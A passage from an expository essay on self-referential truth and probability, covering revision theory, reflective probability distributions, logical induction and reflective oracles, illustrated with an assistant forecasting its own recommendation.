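| Third | not true | true | not true | not true | not true |
| Liar | not true | true | not true | true | not true |

The three sentences end up with the same truth values from any other starting guess. Whatever the guess about the first sentence, exactly one of the other two agrees with it, so exactly one of those two is true after one step. The first sentence is then true after two steps, and after three the second is true and the third is not. An ordinary reader would reach the same conclusion.

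The strong Kleene rules leave all three sentences blank. The second and third can't get a value until the first has one, and the first can't get one until one of the others is true or both are false. Most other versions of Kripke's approach also leave all three blank. An exception is supervaluation that considers only ways of filling in the blanks that make exactly one of any sentence and its negation true. Since the third sentence is the negation of the second, every such filling makes the first one true.

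Sentences can now be grouped by how they behave in revision sequences. Some settle on the same truth value whatever the first hypothesis, and Gupta and Belnap call these categorically true or categorically false. The truth-teller settles on whatever value the first hypothesis gave it, and the liar never settles. The theory therefore distinguishes the truth-teller from the liar, while Kripke's least fixed point assigns no truth value to either. If an assistant's answer to a question behaves like the truth-teller, either answer will hold up once given, but if it behaves like the liar, neither will.

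### Revising a probability

The same procedure works for the supplier forecast, with the reaction function f as the revision rule. The forecaster starts with a trial forecast p, computes f(p), uses the result as the next forecast, and repeats. These are the first three revisions from three starting points.

| Reaction function | From 0 | From 0.5 | From 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| f(p) = 0.3 + 0.5p | 0.3, 0.45, 0.525 | 0.55, 0.575, 0.5875 | 0.7, 0.65, 0.625 |
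| f(p) = 1 − p | 1, 0, 1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 0.2, 0.8, 0.2 |
| f(p) = p | 0, 0, 0 | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 0.8, 0.8, 0.8 |
| f(p) = 1 if p < 1/2, otherwise 0 | 1, 0, 1 | 0, 1, 0 | 0, 1, 0 |

The first assistant's forecasts approach 0.6 from any starting value, and each revision halves the remaining distance. The second assistant's forecasts alternate forever unless they start at exactly 0.5. The third assistant is the same case as the truth-teller. The fourth behaves like the liar from any starting value, because the first revision takes the forecast to 0 or 1 and each later revision switches it to the other.

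For the first assistant, revising from 0 gives the lower ends of the ranges that Kripke's method produced (0.3, 0.45, 0.525), and revising from 1 gives the upper ends (0.8, 0.7, 0.65). The two methods agree because this assistant's reaction function is increasing, so the lowest possible forecast always leads to the lowest possible outcome. With the reaction function 1 − p, the two ends swap places at each step, which is why the range never narrowed.

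A theorem that Stefan Banach published in 1922 shows that the shrinking condition that makes a fixed point unique also guarantees that revision will find it. In symbols, there is a constant c below 1 such that, for any two forecasts p and q,

|f(p) − f(q)| ≤ c|p − q|.

A function of this kind is called a contraction, and repeated revision converges to its one fixed point from any starting forecast. Each revision is at most c times as large as the one before, so the forecasts converge to some number, and because f is continuous, that number is a fixed point. There can't be a second fixed point, because f would leave the distance between the two unchanged, while a contraction has to shrink it. By the theorem, the distance to the fixed point after any revision is also at most c/(1 − c) times the size of that revision. For the first assistant c is 0.5, so when the forecast has just moved from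 0.45 to 0.525, the fixed point is at most 0.075 away, which is exactly the actual distance.

The condition is sufficient but not necessary, and a continuous reaction needn't meet it. In the earlier example, the assistant's probability of recommending A falls in a straight line from 1 to 0 as the forecast rises from 0.49 to 0.51. A trial forecast of 0.501 leads to 0.45, then 1, then 0, then 1 again, so revision moves away from the correct forecast of 0.5. Revision also moves away from the unstable fixed point at 0.6 in the bank-run example. If the reaction there rises steadily with the forecast, revision converges to 0.1 from any start below 0.6 and to 0.9 from any start above it.

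It sometimes helps to take smaller steps, such as moving only halfway from p to f(p) each time. This leaves the fixed points unchanged, because a forecast that equals f(p) still doesn't move. The assistant with the reaction 1 − p then reaches 0.5 in a single step. The contrary assistant has no fixed point, and changing the step size doesn't create one.

### After infinitely many steps

For some sentences, no finite number of revisions is enough. Take an endless chain that begins with "snow is white", in which each later sentence states that the one before it is true. The sentence "every sentence in the chain is true" needs more than any finite number of revisions. Kripke could combine the results of all his finite rounds because no value changed once assigned. In a revision sequence, the liar's value has changed infinitely often after all the finite steps, and there is no last step to copy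 its value from.

In all the main versions, a sentence that has settled keeps its value at such a limit stage, but the versions treat unsettled sentences differently. Herzberger counts them all as not true. Gupta's first version returned each one to its starting value. Belnap, and later Gupta and Belnap together, allow any value, and count a sentence as categorical only if it settles in every sequence that these choices permit.

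The choice of limit rule affects which statements count as true. Two separate liar sentences that start with opposite values, one true and the other not true, disagree at every finite step. Herzberger's rule makes both not true at the first limit, and they change together from then on. "Either both are true or neither is" therefore stays true, although nothing connects the two sentences. If we can choose the limit values freely, some sequences keep the liars apart and others keep them together, so the statement is not categorical. Aladdin Yaqūb wanted to exclude even the sequences in which independent liars always agree. He regarded their agreement as an artifact of the method and proposed further constraints linking one limit stage to another.

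A drawback of free choice is that a limit hypothesis may count both a sentence and its negation as true. The next revision fixes this, but the problem can return at the next limit. Gupta and Belnap therefore considered two standards. The stricter one requires a sentence's truth value to eventually stop changing, while the looser one ignores changes confined to finitely many steps after a limit. Only the looser standard always validates the principle that a sentence's negation is true if and only if the sentence is not true. Philip Kremer later objected that the looser standard, unlike the stricter one, can make truth behave non-classically even in a language without vicious circular reference. Gupta and Belnap did not commit to either standard.

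The usual limit rules are too weak for probabilities. The forecasts 0.3, 0.45, 0.525 and so on approach 0.6 without ever settling on a number, so a rule that preserves only settled values would allow the limit forecast to be 0.1. Campbell-Moore (2019), in *Limits in the Revision Theory*, proposes that the limit should also preserve more general properties. If every forecast from some step onwards lies between 0.5 and 0.6, the limit must too. The same holds for 0.59 to 0.6 and for every narrower interval that ends at 0.6. Only 0.6 lies in all of these intervals, so the limit must be 0.6.

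Not every property can carry over to the limit. All these forecasts are below 0.6, and no number could satisfy that condition and all the others. Campbell-Moore therefore admits only closed properties, which the limit of a sequence must have if every member of the sequence has them. Being at most 0.6 is closed, but being below 0.6 isn't, because numbers below 0.6 can converge to 0.6 itself. She shows that in the hypothesis spaces used for truth and probability, at least one limit hypothesis always meets all the closed requirements together. If the probabilities of a sentence and its negation add up to 1 at every step, they still do at the limit. In the theory of truth, her strongest version of the rule also prevents a limit hypothesis from counting both a sentence and its negation as true.

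The rule gives a less welcome result for a forecast that alternates between 0 and 1. "Is either 0 or 1" is a closed property, so the limit must also be 0 or 1, although 1/2 might seem a better summary. Campbell-Moore considers applying the rule only to convex properties. If two probability functions have such a property, so does every weighted average of them. This change would allow 1/2 as the limit, but it would also allow every other number from 0 to 1.

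### Counting how often a sentence is true

We can also summarise an alternating sequence by counting. Leitgeb suggested that the probability of a sentence should be the proportion of steps at which it is true, so a sentence that repeats the pattern "true, true, false" gets 2/3 and the liar gets 1/2. This distinguishes the two sentences, while the label "never settles" covers both.

The liar's probability of 1/2 can also be derived without counting. Leitgeb (2008), in *On the Probabilistic Convention T*, requires a sentence S and the sentence "S is true" to have the same probability. The liar is the negation of "the liar is true", so their probabilities must add up to 1. The requirement makes them equal, so both are 1/2. Counting also satisfies the requirement, because "S is true" has the same history as S, one step later, and a one-step delay does not change a long-run proportion.

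Long-run proportions don't always exist. For example, a sentence can change its value only at steps 3, 9, 27 and so on. Each run is then twice as long as everything before it, so the proportion of true steps keeps swinging between 2/3 or more and 1/3 or less. Leitgeb handled such cases with a generalised limit, which assigns a number even to sequences that don't converge. Counting only the finite steps can also mislead, since "every sentence in the chain is true" may be false at all of them and would then get probability 0. Campbell-Moore, Horsten and Leitgeb (2018), in *Probability for the Revision Theory of Truth*, extend the count beyond the finite steps. They take finite samples of stages from the whole sequence, work out the proportion in each sample, and assign the value that enough of the samples approximate. Some of the resulting probabilities depend on how "enough" is defined, which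 is a mathematical choice.

These numbers are not forecasts in the manager's sense. A sentence about whether a coin landed heads has the same truth value at every step after the first, so in the long run it gets 0 or 1 even if nobody has looked at the coin. Leitgeb introduced his principle as a principle about rational degrees of belief, but Campbell-Moore and colleagues say they are measuring a "semantic" probability. They suggest only that a rational person's beliefs might be weighted averages of such values.

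The contrary assistant shows most clearly how a frequency differs from a forecast. Let each trial forecast be the proportion of earlier trials in which the assistant recommended A, starting from 0. The assistant recommends A whenever the forecast is below 1/2, so the forecasts run 0, 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/2, 2/5, 1/2, 3/7, and they converge on 1/2. This is ordinary revision with ever smaller steps, because each new outcome moves the average less than the one before. But 1/2 is not a fixed point, because an assistant that has announced a forecast of 1/2 will certainly recommend B. The number correctly describes the share of A in a long series of trials, even though the forecast in every one of those trials was wrong.

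The same problem arises at values other than 1/2. Campbell-Moore gives the example of the sentence "This sentence's probability is not above 0.2", whose frequency converges to 0.2. The corresponding assistant recommends A if and only if its forecast of doing so is at most 0.2. If it announces the limiting frequency of 0.2, it is therefore certain to recommend A. The limiting frequency is useful for locating the point where the behaviour jumps, but not for predicting what the assistant does there.

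### Rational choice as a circular definition

Philosophers have used Gupta and Belnap's method on concepts other than truth, such as rational choice, because it applies to any circular definition. Each player in a game wants the best reply to what the other will rationally do, so whether one player's action is rational depends on whether the other's is. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, Chapuis applied revision to rational decisions in 2003, and Bruni and Sillari developed the connection further in 2018.

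Bruni's *Course notes on finite games and rational choice* (2018) defines a rational action as the best reply to an action that is rational for the opponent. The definition is for two-player games without ties, where each action has exactly one best reply. It is useless as a test, because applying it to one player's action requires having already applied it to the other's. It can still be used as a revision rule, starting from a guess about which actions are rational.

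Suppose the assistant will recommend a supplier, and the manager will prepare a contract with one before hearing the recommendation. Both gain if they choose the same supplier, and they gain more if it is A. The first number in each cell is the assistant's payoff and the second is the manager's.

| | Manager prepares A | Manager prepares B |
|---|---|---|
| Assistant recommends A | 2, 2 | 0, 0 |
| Assistant recommends B | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

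If we start from the hypothesis that A is the rational choice for both players, each player's best reply to the other is A, so revision changes nothing. The same is true of B. But if we start with A for the assistant and B for the manager, the assistant's best reply is B and the manager's is A, so the two swap. The next revision swaps them back, and their choices never match. The game can therefore behave like either the truth-teller or the liar, depending on the starting hypothesis.

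The two stable hypotheses are the game's two Nash equilibria in which neither player randomises. In a Nash equilibrium, no player can gain by changing only their own action. Stable hypotheses correspond exactly to such equilibria in every two-player game without ties, provided that a hypothesis names one action for each player, because revision leaves a pair of actions unchanged if and only if each is the best reply to the other. This is the simplest case of the equivalence between revision theory and game theory on which Bruni and Sillari worked. Bruni also considers games with ties, where an action may have several best replies, and draws on stricter notions of equilibrium that allow for an opponent's occasional mistakes.

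Given this equivalence, revision would settle within two steps from any starting hypothesis if recommending A were better for the assistant whatever the manager did. In the game above, revision doesn't explain why the players should end up at A rather than B, even though both prefer A. If the manager wanted to match while the assistant wanted to differ, the hypotheses would cycle through all four combinations forever. Game theorists usually answer that case with an equilibrium in which the players choose at random, but revising definite actions can't reach it, just as revising the values 0 and 1 can't reach 1/2.

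### Classical logic without a final answer

Unlike Kripke's theory, the revision theory keeps ordinary logic. Evaluation at each step is two-valued, so every revised hypothesis makes both "the liar is true or it is not" and "every sentence is either true or not true" true. The revision theory of probability likewise keeps the usual laws of probability, at least for finite combinations of sentences. An assistant that reasons this way can discuss its own answers without giving up the law of excluded middle.

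The drawback, as Campbell-Moore notes in her work on self-referential probability, is that revision produces a whole sequence of interpretations, and it is hard to identify any one of them as correct. Each hypothesis gives the liar a value that the next one reverses. Gupta and Belnap accept this. On their view, the meaning of "true" is the revision rule itself, not any list of truths it produces. They see an advantage in the fact that the facts completely determine the rule, whereas in Kripke's theory the same facts allow several fixed points, with different verdicts on the truth-teller. That may be a good answer about the meaning of a word, but it is less useful to an assistant that has to output one number.

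A computer also cannot apply the full theory. Kremer proved in 1993 that, for some circular definitions, no program can list exactly the valid sentences under either the stricter or the looser standard. A machine could instead apply the versions of the theory that use only finite sequences of revisions, which have complete proof systems.

For many questions, a finite version without limit stages is enough. If n sentences refer only to one another and to known facts, they have 2ⁿ possible hypotheses, so every sequence starts repeating within 2ⁿ steps. The three-sentence example has eight starting hypotheses. A program can check all of them to determine whether each sentence settles, whether the result depends on the starting hypothesis, and what cycle the unsettled sentences follow.

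When its predictions are probabilities, a machine can stop revising early if it knows that its reaction is a contraction. Starting from 0, the first assistant gets within 0.001 of its fixed point after ten revisions, and it can use Banach's bound to determine when it is close enough. If it also knows that its reaction is a straight line, two trials are still enough to find the fixed point.

If f is not a contraction, the machine should test a candidate prediction by evaluating f at it before announcing it. For example, if the forecasts alternate between 0 and 1, the machine might try their average, 0.5. The test shows that 0.5 is correct for the assistant with the reaction 1 − p but wrong for the contrary assistant. If different starting points lead to different fixed points, they all pass the test.

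This procedure assumes that the trial forecasts don't affect the outcome being predicted. When a developer retrains a forecaster on the outcomes of its published forecasts, each step changes the world before the next one begins. A language model has a similar problem if it writes "0, then 0.3, then 0.45" in a file it will read tomorrow. The function f describes how the model reacts to a single announced number, and the model may react differently to a list of discarded ones.

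## Assigning probabilities to statements about those same probabilities

After the assistant announces a forecast of 0.6, the manager might ask how sure it is that 0.6 is its forecast, and the obvious reply is "certain". The introspection principle generalizes this reply to the rule that an agent with credence x in a sentence is certain that its credence is x. A system that reasons about its own later answers seems to need a rule like this, but combining the rule with the ordinary laws of probability leads to a contradiction. Kripke's approach avoids the contradiction by giving some sentences a range of probabilities, and the revision theory avoids it by never reaching a final answer. Two later theories keep a single number for every sentence and instead weaken the introspection principle very slightly.

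### A contradiction in a few lines

Let L be the probabilistic liar, "my probability is below 1/2". Campbell-Moore derives the contradiction from two cases:

1. Suppose the agent's credence in L is 1/2 or more. By introspection, the agent is certain of this. It is then certain that L is false, so its credence in L is 0.
2. Suppose the agent's credence in L is below 1/2. By introspection, the agent is certain of this, which is exactly what L states. Its credence in L is therefore 1.

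Each case contradicts its own assumption. Apart from introspection, the proof uses only two laws of probability: provably equivalent sentences have the same probability, and if a sentence has probability 1, its negation has probability 0.

The philosopher Michael Caie used this result to argue that rational credences may have to break the laws of probability. Egan and Elga (2005) instead argued from cases like the contrary assistant that a rational agent should never believe it is an "anti-expert", meaning that its opinions on some subject run opposite to the truth. The contrary assistant would then have to doubt its own instructions, even if it can read them plainly. Campbell-Moore replies that such doubt cannot resolve the problem for L, because arithmetic alone proves that L is equivalent to the statement about its probability.

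Her own solution is to reword the principle using "true". If it is *true* that an agent's credence is at least r, the agent is certain that it is, and if it is *true* that the credence is not at least r, the agent is certain of that too. In Kripke's least fixed point, neither "my credence in L is at least 1/2" nor its negation is true, so the reworded principle requires nothing of the agent there, though it still applies to grounded sentences. But the agent is left with a range for L, so it can't give a manager a single number.

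### Certainty within any margin

*Definability of Truth in Probabilistic Logic*, by Paul Christiano, Eliezer Yudkowsky, Marcello Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász, offers a repair that does give one number. They were dissatisfied with theories that leave some sentences undefined, because those theories don't limit how many sentences are undefined. They showed that a language that can't contain its own truth predicate can still contain a symbol for its own probability function. *Early draft of naturalistic reflection paper* (2013), an announcement by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), describes this result as a "loophole" in Tarski's theorem.

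Let P(φ) be the probability that the system actually gives to the sentence φ. P must be coherent, which means that we can assign weights to the possible models of the language so that P(φ) is the total weight of the models in which φ is true. P must also satisfy a reflection principle for all fractions a and b:

if a < P(φ) < b, then P("a < P(φ) < b") = 1.

A system with credence 0.6 in φ is therefore certain that its credence lies between 0.59 and 0.61, and also between 0.5999 and 0.6001. It need not be certain that its credence is exactly 0.6.

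The inequalities have to be strict because of sentences like "my probability for this sentence is below 0.3". If the system gave it more than 0.3, it would be certain that it had, and would have to give the sentence 0. If it gave it less than 0.3, it would be certain of that too, and would have to give it 1. The probability must therefore be exactly 0.3. This is consistent because every interval the principle covers that contains 0.3 extends to both sides of it. The system is certain that its probability for the sentence is between 0.2999 and 0.3001, but it has credence 0.3 that the number is below 0.3 and credence 0.7 that it is 0.3 or more. If the principle also covered a ≤ P(φ) ≤ b, setting both a and b to 0.3 would make the system certain that the number is exactly 0.3. It would then be certain that the sentence is false, which contradicts giving it 0.3.

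The principle must also run in only one direction, as the *Walkthrough of “Definability of Truth in Probabilistic Logic”* shows with a sentence G, "my probability is below 1". If the principle used "if and only if" instead of "if", P(G) would be below 1 exactly when the system was certain that it was below 1. Being certain of that means giving G probability 1, so this is a contradiction. The one-way principle avoids the contradiction and gives G probability 1. The system is then certain that P(G) is below 1, which is false. It is also certain that P(G) is above 0.9, above 0.99 and so on, so its error is smaller than any positive fraction. The *Walkthrough* accepts this drawback of the method, which it describes as "tolerating an infinitesimal error".

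### A fixed point for sets

We can't use Brouwer's theorem to prove that such a P exists, because it requires a function that maps each trial distribution to exactly one distribution. Given a trial distribution Q, the reflection principle requires only that a system be certain of every true statement about Q of the form "the probability of φ is between a and b". Many coherent distributions meet this requirement, so the principle doesn't define such a function. Let F(Q) be the set of these distributions. The principle holds for P if P belongs to F(P).

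The liar L shows how this helps. If Q assigns L a probability below 1/2, every distribution in F(Q) assigns it 1, and if Q assigns it a probability above 1/2, they all assign it 0. If Q assigns it exactly 1/2, the statements about Q don't settle whether L is true, so F(Q) contains distributions that assign L any probability from 0 to 1. The graph is the same as the contrary assistant's, except that a vertical line fills the jump and crosses the diagonal at 1/2.

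Kakutani's fixed-point theorem extends Brouwer's to functions like F, whose values are sets. It requires the coherent distributions to form a compact, convex space, and each F(Q) to be non-empty and to contain every mixture of its members. It also requires F to have a closed graph, which means that if trial distributions Q₁, Q₂, … approach Q, and distributions picked from F(Q₁), F(Q₂), … approach P, then P belongs to F(Q). The graph is closed because the principle uses strict inequalities. If Q(φ) is strictly between a and b, then from some point on so are Q₁(φ), Q₂(φ), …. From that point, the distributions we picked assign probability 1 to the statement that φ's probability is between a and b, and so does their limit P. If the principle included the endpoints, Q(φ) could equal a while all the earlier values were slightly below it, and this argument would fail.

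Kakutani's theorem guarantees that a suitable P exists but gives no procedure for finding it, and no program can compute one. A coherent P that assigns probability 1 to the axioms of arithmetic also assigns 1 to every theorem and 0 to every sentence the axioms refute. A program that computed P even roughly could therefore separate the theorems from the refutable sentences, which is impossible by a standard result in computability theory.

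Later work found limits on what such a system can believe about itself, and the sentence G is enough to show them. *Reflective probability distributions and standard models of arithmetic* proves that every coherent, reflective distribution gives probability zero to any set of standard theories of arithmetic. The system is certain that P(G) is less than 1, but also that the gap is less than 1/10, less than 1/100 and so on. No ordinary positive number is that small, so the system must be certain that its numbers include non-standard ones, larger than all of 1, 2, 3 and so on.

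The second limit is that the system obeys the reflection principle but can't be certain that it does. If it were certain, it could apply the principle to the fact that P(G) is below 1, which it is already certain of, and conclude that it is certain of G. That would mean P(G) equals 1, which is a contradiction. *Reflective probabilistic logic cannot assign positive probability to its own coherence* gives the stronger result that the system must assign probability zero to the claim that it is coherent and also obeys the principle. If the manager asked such an assistant why its reports about its own credences are reliable, it could not cite the reflection principle, even though the principle is what makes them reliable.

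### Beliefs as market prices

*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) gives up perfect coherence on any particular day to obtain a process that a computer can run. It deals with uncertainty about facts that follow from what one already knows, such as the 87,653rd digit of π or the output of a program whose code we have but haven't had time to run. Ordinary probability theory doesn't allow such uncertainty, because it requires anyone who is certain of the axioms to be certain of everything that follows from them.

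"Logical Induction" treats a reasoner's probabilities as prices. Each day the reasoner posts a price between $0 and $1 for a share in each sentence. The share is worth $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false. Meanwhile, a slow deductive process adds to a list of proved theorems. Traders see the prices so far and decide how much to buy or sell.

Suppose the reasoner prices "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents every day, and a trader buys one share a day. If the theorem appears on the list on day 10, the trader has spent $5 by then, and from that day on it gains another 50 cents with every purchase. A trader exploits the market if its possible losses are bounded but its possible gains are not. We calculate these gains and losses by valuing the trader's shares under every assignment of truth values that the deductive process has not yet ruled out. The reasoner is a logical inductor if no efficient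 trader exploits its prices. A trader is efficient if the time it takes to write down its strategy for day n grows no faster than some power of n.

Traders must also respond continuously to prices, so that a very small change in price produces only a small change in the order. Otherwise, a trader could buy the liar L at any price below 50 cents and sell it at any other price, and no price would balance the market. If a continuous trader buys at 49 cents and sells at 51, there must be a price in between at which it does neither.

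The algorithm sets each day's prices as follows:

1. It goes through the efficient traders, adding another to its collection each day, and scales down their orders so that none can lose more than a fixed budget.
2. It combines them into one large trader, giving later traders and larger budgets less weight. If any efficient trader could exploit the market, so could the combined one.
3. It looks for prices at which the combined trader can gain almost nothing, whatever turns out to be true. On day n the limit is 2⁻ⁿ dollars, so the gains over all days add up to less than $1.

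Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees that step 3 succeeds. Suppose we adjust a set of trial prices by adding to each one the number of shares the combined trader would buy at those prices, or subtracting the number it would sell, while keeping every price between $0 and $1. This adjustment is continuous, so it leaves at least one set of prices unchanged. At those prices, the trader either doesn't trade a sentence, buys it at $1 or sells it at $0, so it can't profit. Because each day involves only finitely many sentences and an approximate answer is enough, a program can find suitable prices by trying one set of fractions after another.

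### Knowledge of present and future prices

A logical inductor learns patterns among theorems before anyone has proved them. If an efficient program generates a sequence of theorems, the inductor's price for the nth theorem on day n approaches $1 as n grows, even if the proof takes far longer than n days to find. The inductor can learn patterns in statements about its own prices in the same way, because those are also statements about a computation.

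This gives a version of introspection with small margins for a series of statements of the form "today's price of this sentence is between a and b". The inductor gives such a statement a probability above 1 − ε if the price is inside the interval by more than a margin δ, and below ε if the price is outside by more than δ. Both δ and ε shrink towards zero over time. The theorem guarantees nothing about prices within δ of an endpoint, where the paradoxes arise.

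The inductor also comes to trust its later prices. In the long run its price for a sentence today matches the price it expects to set on a given later day. If the assistant expects that another week of analysis will bring its probability for A to 0.7 on average, it should already be saying 0.7. Garrabrant and colleagues also prove a conditional form, roughly that

E(φ now, given that the later price of φ is above p) ≥ p,

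where E stands for the inductor's present expectation. If we ask how likely φ is, supposing that it will later give φ more than 95 per cent, the answer is at least 95 per cent, even if φ looks unlikely today.

Taken literally, this would be wrong for a sentence such as "next week's price of this sentence is below 0.5". If next week's price is 0.5 or more, the sentence is false, so the inductor shouldn't defer to that price. The theorem allows for this by replacing the sharp condition "above p" with one that fades in gradually just above p. The inductor gives the sentence a probability near 0 if told that the later price will be exactly 0.5, but roughly 0.5 if told only that the price will be extremely close to 0.5. It can therefore defer to its later prices in general and still identify when a paradox will make them wrong.

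### Why the price of a paradox settles at its threshold

Suppose each day has its own copy of the sentence "today's price of this sentence is below 0.3". Garrabrant and colleagues prove that the price of the current day's copy converges to 0.3 as the days go on, and that the same holds for any threshold p strictly between 0 and 1. The table shows what a trader could gain from one share.

| Today's price | The sentence is | Gain from buying | Gain from selling |
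|---|---|---|---|
| $0.20 | true | $0.80 | −$0.80 |
| $0.29 | true | $0.71 | −$0.71 |
| $0.31 | false | −$0.31 | $0.31 |
| $0.40 | false | −$0.40 | $0.40 |

Suppose the price did not converge to 0.3 because it fell below 0.29 on infinitely many days. A trader could then buy a full share when the price is 0.29 or less, nothing when it is 0.30 or more, and a proportional fraction in between. This strategy is continuous, and it buys only when the price is below 0.3, so every share it buys turns out to be worth $1. To limit its risk, the trader never holds more than one share in total whose value is still unproved, and it waits for the deductive process to prove the value of earlier shares before buying more. Its possible loss is then always below $1, while it gains at least 70 cents per share on infinitely many shares. That would exploit the market, so the price can fall below 0.29 on only finitely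 many days.

If the price kept rising above 0.31, a second trader could sell on those days. It would collect more than 31 cents per share and never pay out. The same argument works for 0.299 and 0.301, and for any narrower margin, so the price must converge to 0.3.

The gains in the table don't shrink to zero as the price approaches 0.3. At $0.2999 a buyer would still make 70 cents. But a continuous trader can't switch from buying to selling at a single point, so it can't exploit prices close enough to the threshold. As far as any efficient trader can tell, the price has a 30 per cent chance of being just below 0.3. The proportion of days on which the sentence is true keeps returning to values near 0.3, although the theorem doesn't guarantee that it converges to 0.3.

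### The supplier forecast

Suppose the contrary assistant makes a recommendation every day, and its forecast is a logical inductor's price for "the assistant recommends A today". It recommends A if and only if the price is below 1/2, so the forecasts converge to 1/2. The paradox remains, because a price of 0.4999997 makes the assistant certain to recommend A. A manager who knows its instructions and sees every digit can predict the recommendation perfectly, while one who sees the price rounded to 0.5 can't tell which option it will recommend. This doesn't violate the logical induction criterion, because the first manager's rule, "A if below 1/2, otherwise B", is discontinuous at 1/2. Counting outcomes in the revision theory also gave 1/2 for this assistant, but logical induction further guarantees that no efficient, continuous betting strategy can make unlimited profit from the forecast errors.

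Christiano and his co-authors' theory also gives 1/2, but leaves it uncertain whether the exact value is slightly lower. That uncertainty doesn't help once the number is in a file, because an assistant that reads "0.5" knows the exact value and recommends B.

Both theories work by limiting how precisely anything can respond to the probability. The assistant could have the same limit. If someone added a small random error to the forecast before the assistant saw it, the assistant's chance of recommending A would fall smoothly as the forecast rose. A correct forecast would then exist, although the forecaster would have to state it very precisely.

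The assistant with the reaction 0.3 + 0.5p causes no such trouble. At a price of 50 cents, it recommends A on about 55 per cent of days, so a buyer gains 5 cents a share on average. At 70 cents, it recommends A on about 65 per cent of days, so a seller gains 5 cents a share on average. The only price at which neither side has an advantage is 60 cents. If efficient traders can't predict the assistant's random draws, this suggests that the price will settle at the fixed point of 0.6, even if the forecaster isn't given the formula for f.

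### What holds only in the limit

The manager in the original example asks one question on one day, but the theorems of logical induction describe infinite sequences of similar questions and guarantee nothing about a single answer. We could replace the prices on the first million days with arbitrary ones, and the result would still be a logical inductor.

Garrabrant and colleagues also show that no program can calculate, for every theorem and every margin, a day after which the theorem's price stays within that margin of $1. Such a program would let us decide whether any given sentence is a theorem, which no program can do. We would search for a proof and, at the same time, for a margin that the price falls outside on some day after the calculated one. The first search would succeed for any theorem, and the second for any other sentence, because its price settles below $1.

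"Logical Induction" describes its algorithm as "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical". The algorithm tries out sets of prices by brute force against an ever-growing collection of traders, and it cannot focus on a question that somebody needs answered. Limiting the traders to a narrower class, such as those that need at most about n² steps on day n, would allow a faster process, but it would miss some of the patterns that the slower one learns.

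## Machines that can query their own output probabilities

In computability theory, an oracle is an imaginary device that a program can consult while it runs. A reflective oracle answers questions about the output probabilities of programs that may themselves consult it. Its answers are correct from the first query, but no computer could supply them. Logical induction, by contrast, can run on a computer but is reliable only in the limit. *Reflective Oracles* (Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano, 2015) introduced reflective oracles to let programs predict one another without an endless regress in which each simulates the other.

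### A program that asks about itself

Take a program M that can flip coins and consult the oracle O, and that always ends by printing 1 or 0. For the assistant, let 1 mean "recommend A" and 0 mean "recommend B". The query O(M, p) asks whether M prints 1 with probability above p, and the oracle must follow these rules:

- If the probability is above p, it answers 1.
- If the probability is below p, it answers 0.
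- If the probability is exactly p, it may answer at random, with any odds, and it draws afresh each time a program repeats the question.

Without the freedom in the last rule, the diagonal argument would prove the device impossible. Fallenstein and colleagues show this with a program M that queries the oracle about itself with a threshold of 1/2 and outputs the opposite of the answer, so that M = 1 − O(M, 1/2). If the oracle answers 1 with probability q, M outputs 1 with probability 1 − q.

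1. Suppose 1 − q is above 1/2. The oracle must then always answer 1, so q = 1 and M never prints 1, which is a contradiction.
2. Suppose 1 − q is below 1/2. The oracle must then always answer 0, so q = 0 and M always prints 1, which is also a contradiction.
3. So 1 − q is exactly 1/2. The oracle may then answer at random, and answering 1 half the time gives q = 1/2, as required.

M always prints the opposite of the oracle's answer, but the oracle still follows its rules, which allow either answer when the probability is exactly 1/2. The contrary assistant had no such solution because it read an exact number. M receives a random answer instead, so at the threshold it sometimes prints one output and sometimes the other.

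M can try to exploit this randomness by asking the same question twice, since two different answers show that the probability is exactly 1/2. Suppose it prints 0 if both answers are 1, and otherwise prints 1. It then prints 1 with probability 1 − q². The same reasoning still forces this probability to be 1/2, so the oracle now has to answer 1 about 71 per cent of the time.

A program can also use the oracle to measure an output probability to any desired accuracy, by asking whether the probability is above 1/2, then above 1/4 or 3/4 depending on the answer, and so on. This lets us write the first supplier assistant as a program. It recommends A outright with probability 0.3 and B with probability 0.2. Otherwise it draws a random number between 0 and 1 and recommends A if the number is below p, its own overall probability of recommending A. The number is below p with probability p, so p =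 0.3 + 0.5p, which gives p = 0.6 under every reflective oracle.

### Why reflective oracles exist, and why there are several

The existence proof looks for a fixed point that covers all queries and all programs at once. Fallenstein and colleagues start from a trial pair of lists. One gives the probability that the oracle answers 1 to each query, and the other gives the probability that each program prints 1. They then state what counts as an acceptable revision of the pair:

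1. For a query about M with threshold p, the new entry is 1 if M's old entry is above p, and 0 if it is below. If the two are equal, any entry from 0 to 1 is acceptable.
2. For a program that has finished, the new entry is its output.
3. For a program that has not finished, the new entry comes from looking one step ahead. After an ordinary step, it is the old entry of the program in its new state. If the step is a coin flip or a call to the oracle, it is the average of the old entries for the two possible results, weighted by their probabilities.

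If a pair is an acceptable revision of itself, it describes a reflective oracle, because following a program step by step shows that the probability the pair lists for the program's output is the real one. An infinite-dimensional version of Kakutani's theorem guarantees that such a pair exists. The oracle may answer either way when the queried probability equals the threshold. As in the proof by Christiano et al., this freedom fills in the jump that would otherwise prevent a fixed point.

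The proof also covers programs that may run forever. For these, the entry only has to lie between the probability of printing 1 and the probability of not printing 0, so the oracle in effect divides the probability of running forever between the two outputs.

The rules don't always determine a unique oracle. For example, a program can ask the oracle whether the program itself prints 1 with probability above 1/2, then print the oracle's answer. This program, a truth-teller, can consistently print 1 always, never or half the time, with a different reflective oracle for each case.

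Games have the same ambiguity. Fallenstein and colleagues build players who compare two actions with a single query to the oracle. With payoffs scaled to lie between 0 and 1, a player writes a program that prints 1 with probability 1/2 plus half the expected payoff advantage of action 1 over action 0. The player asks the oracle whether this probability is above 1/2, then takes action 1 if the answer is yes and action 0 if it is no. The oracle's answers are consistent exactly when the players' probabilities form a Nash equilibrium, and every equilibrium has an oracle that produces it.

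The earlier game, in which the assistant and the manager both gain by choosing the same supplier, has three equilibria: both choose A, both choose B, or each independently chooses A with probability 1/3. Revising definite actions could never produce the last one, but a reflective oracle can, because its answers can be random. However, the choice of oracle already determines which of the three equilibria the players reach, and nothing in their reasoning explains why it is that one.

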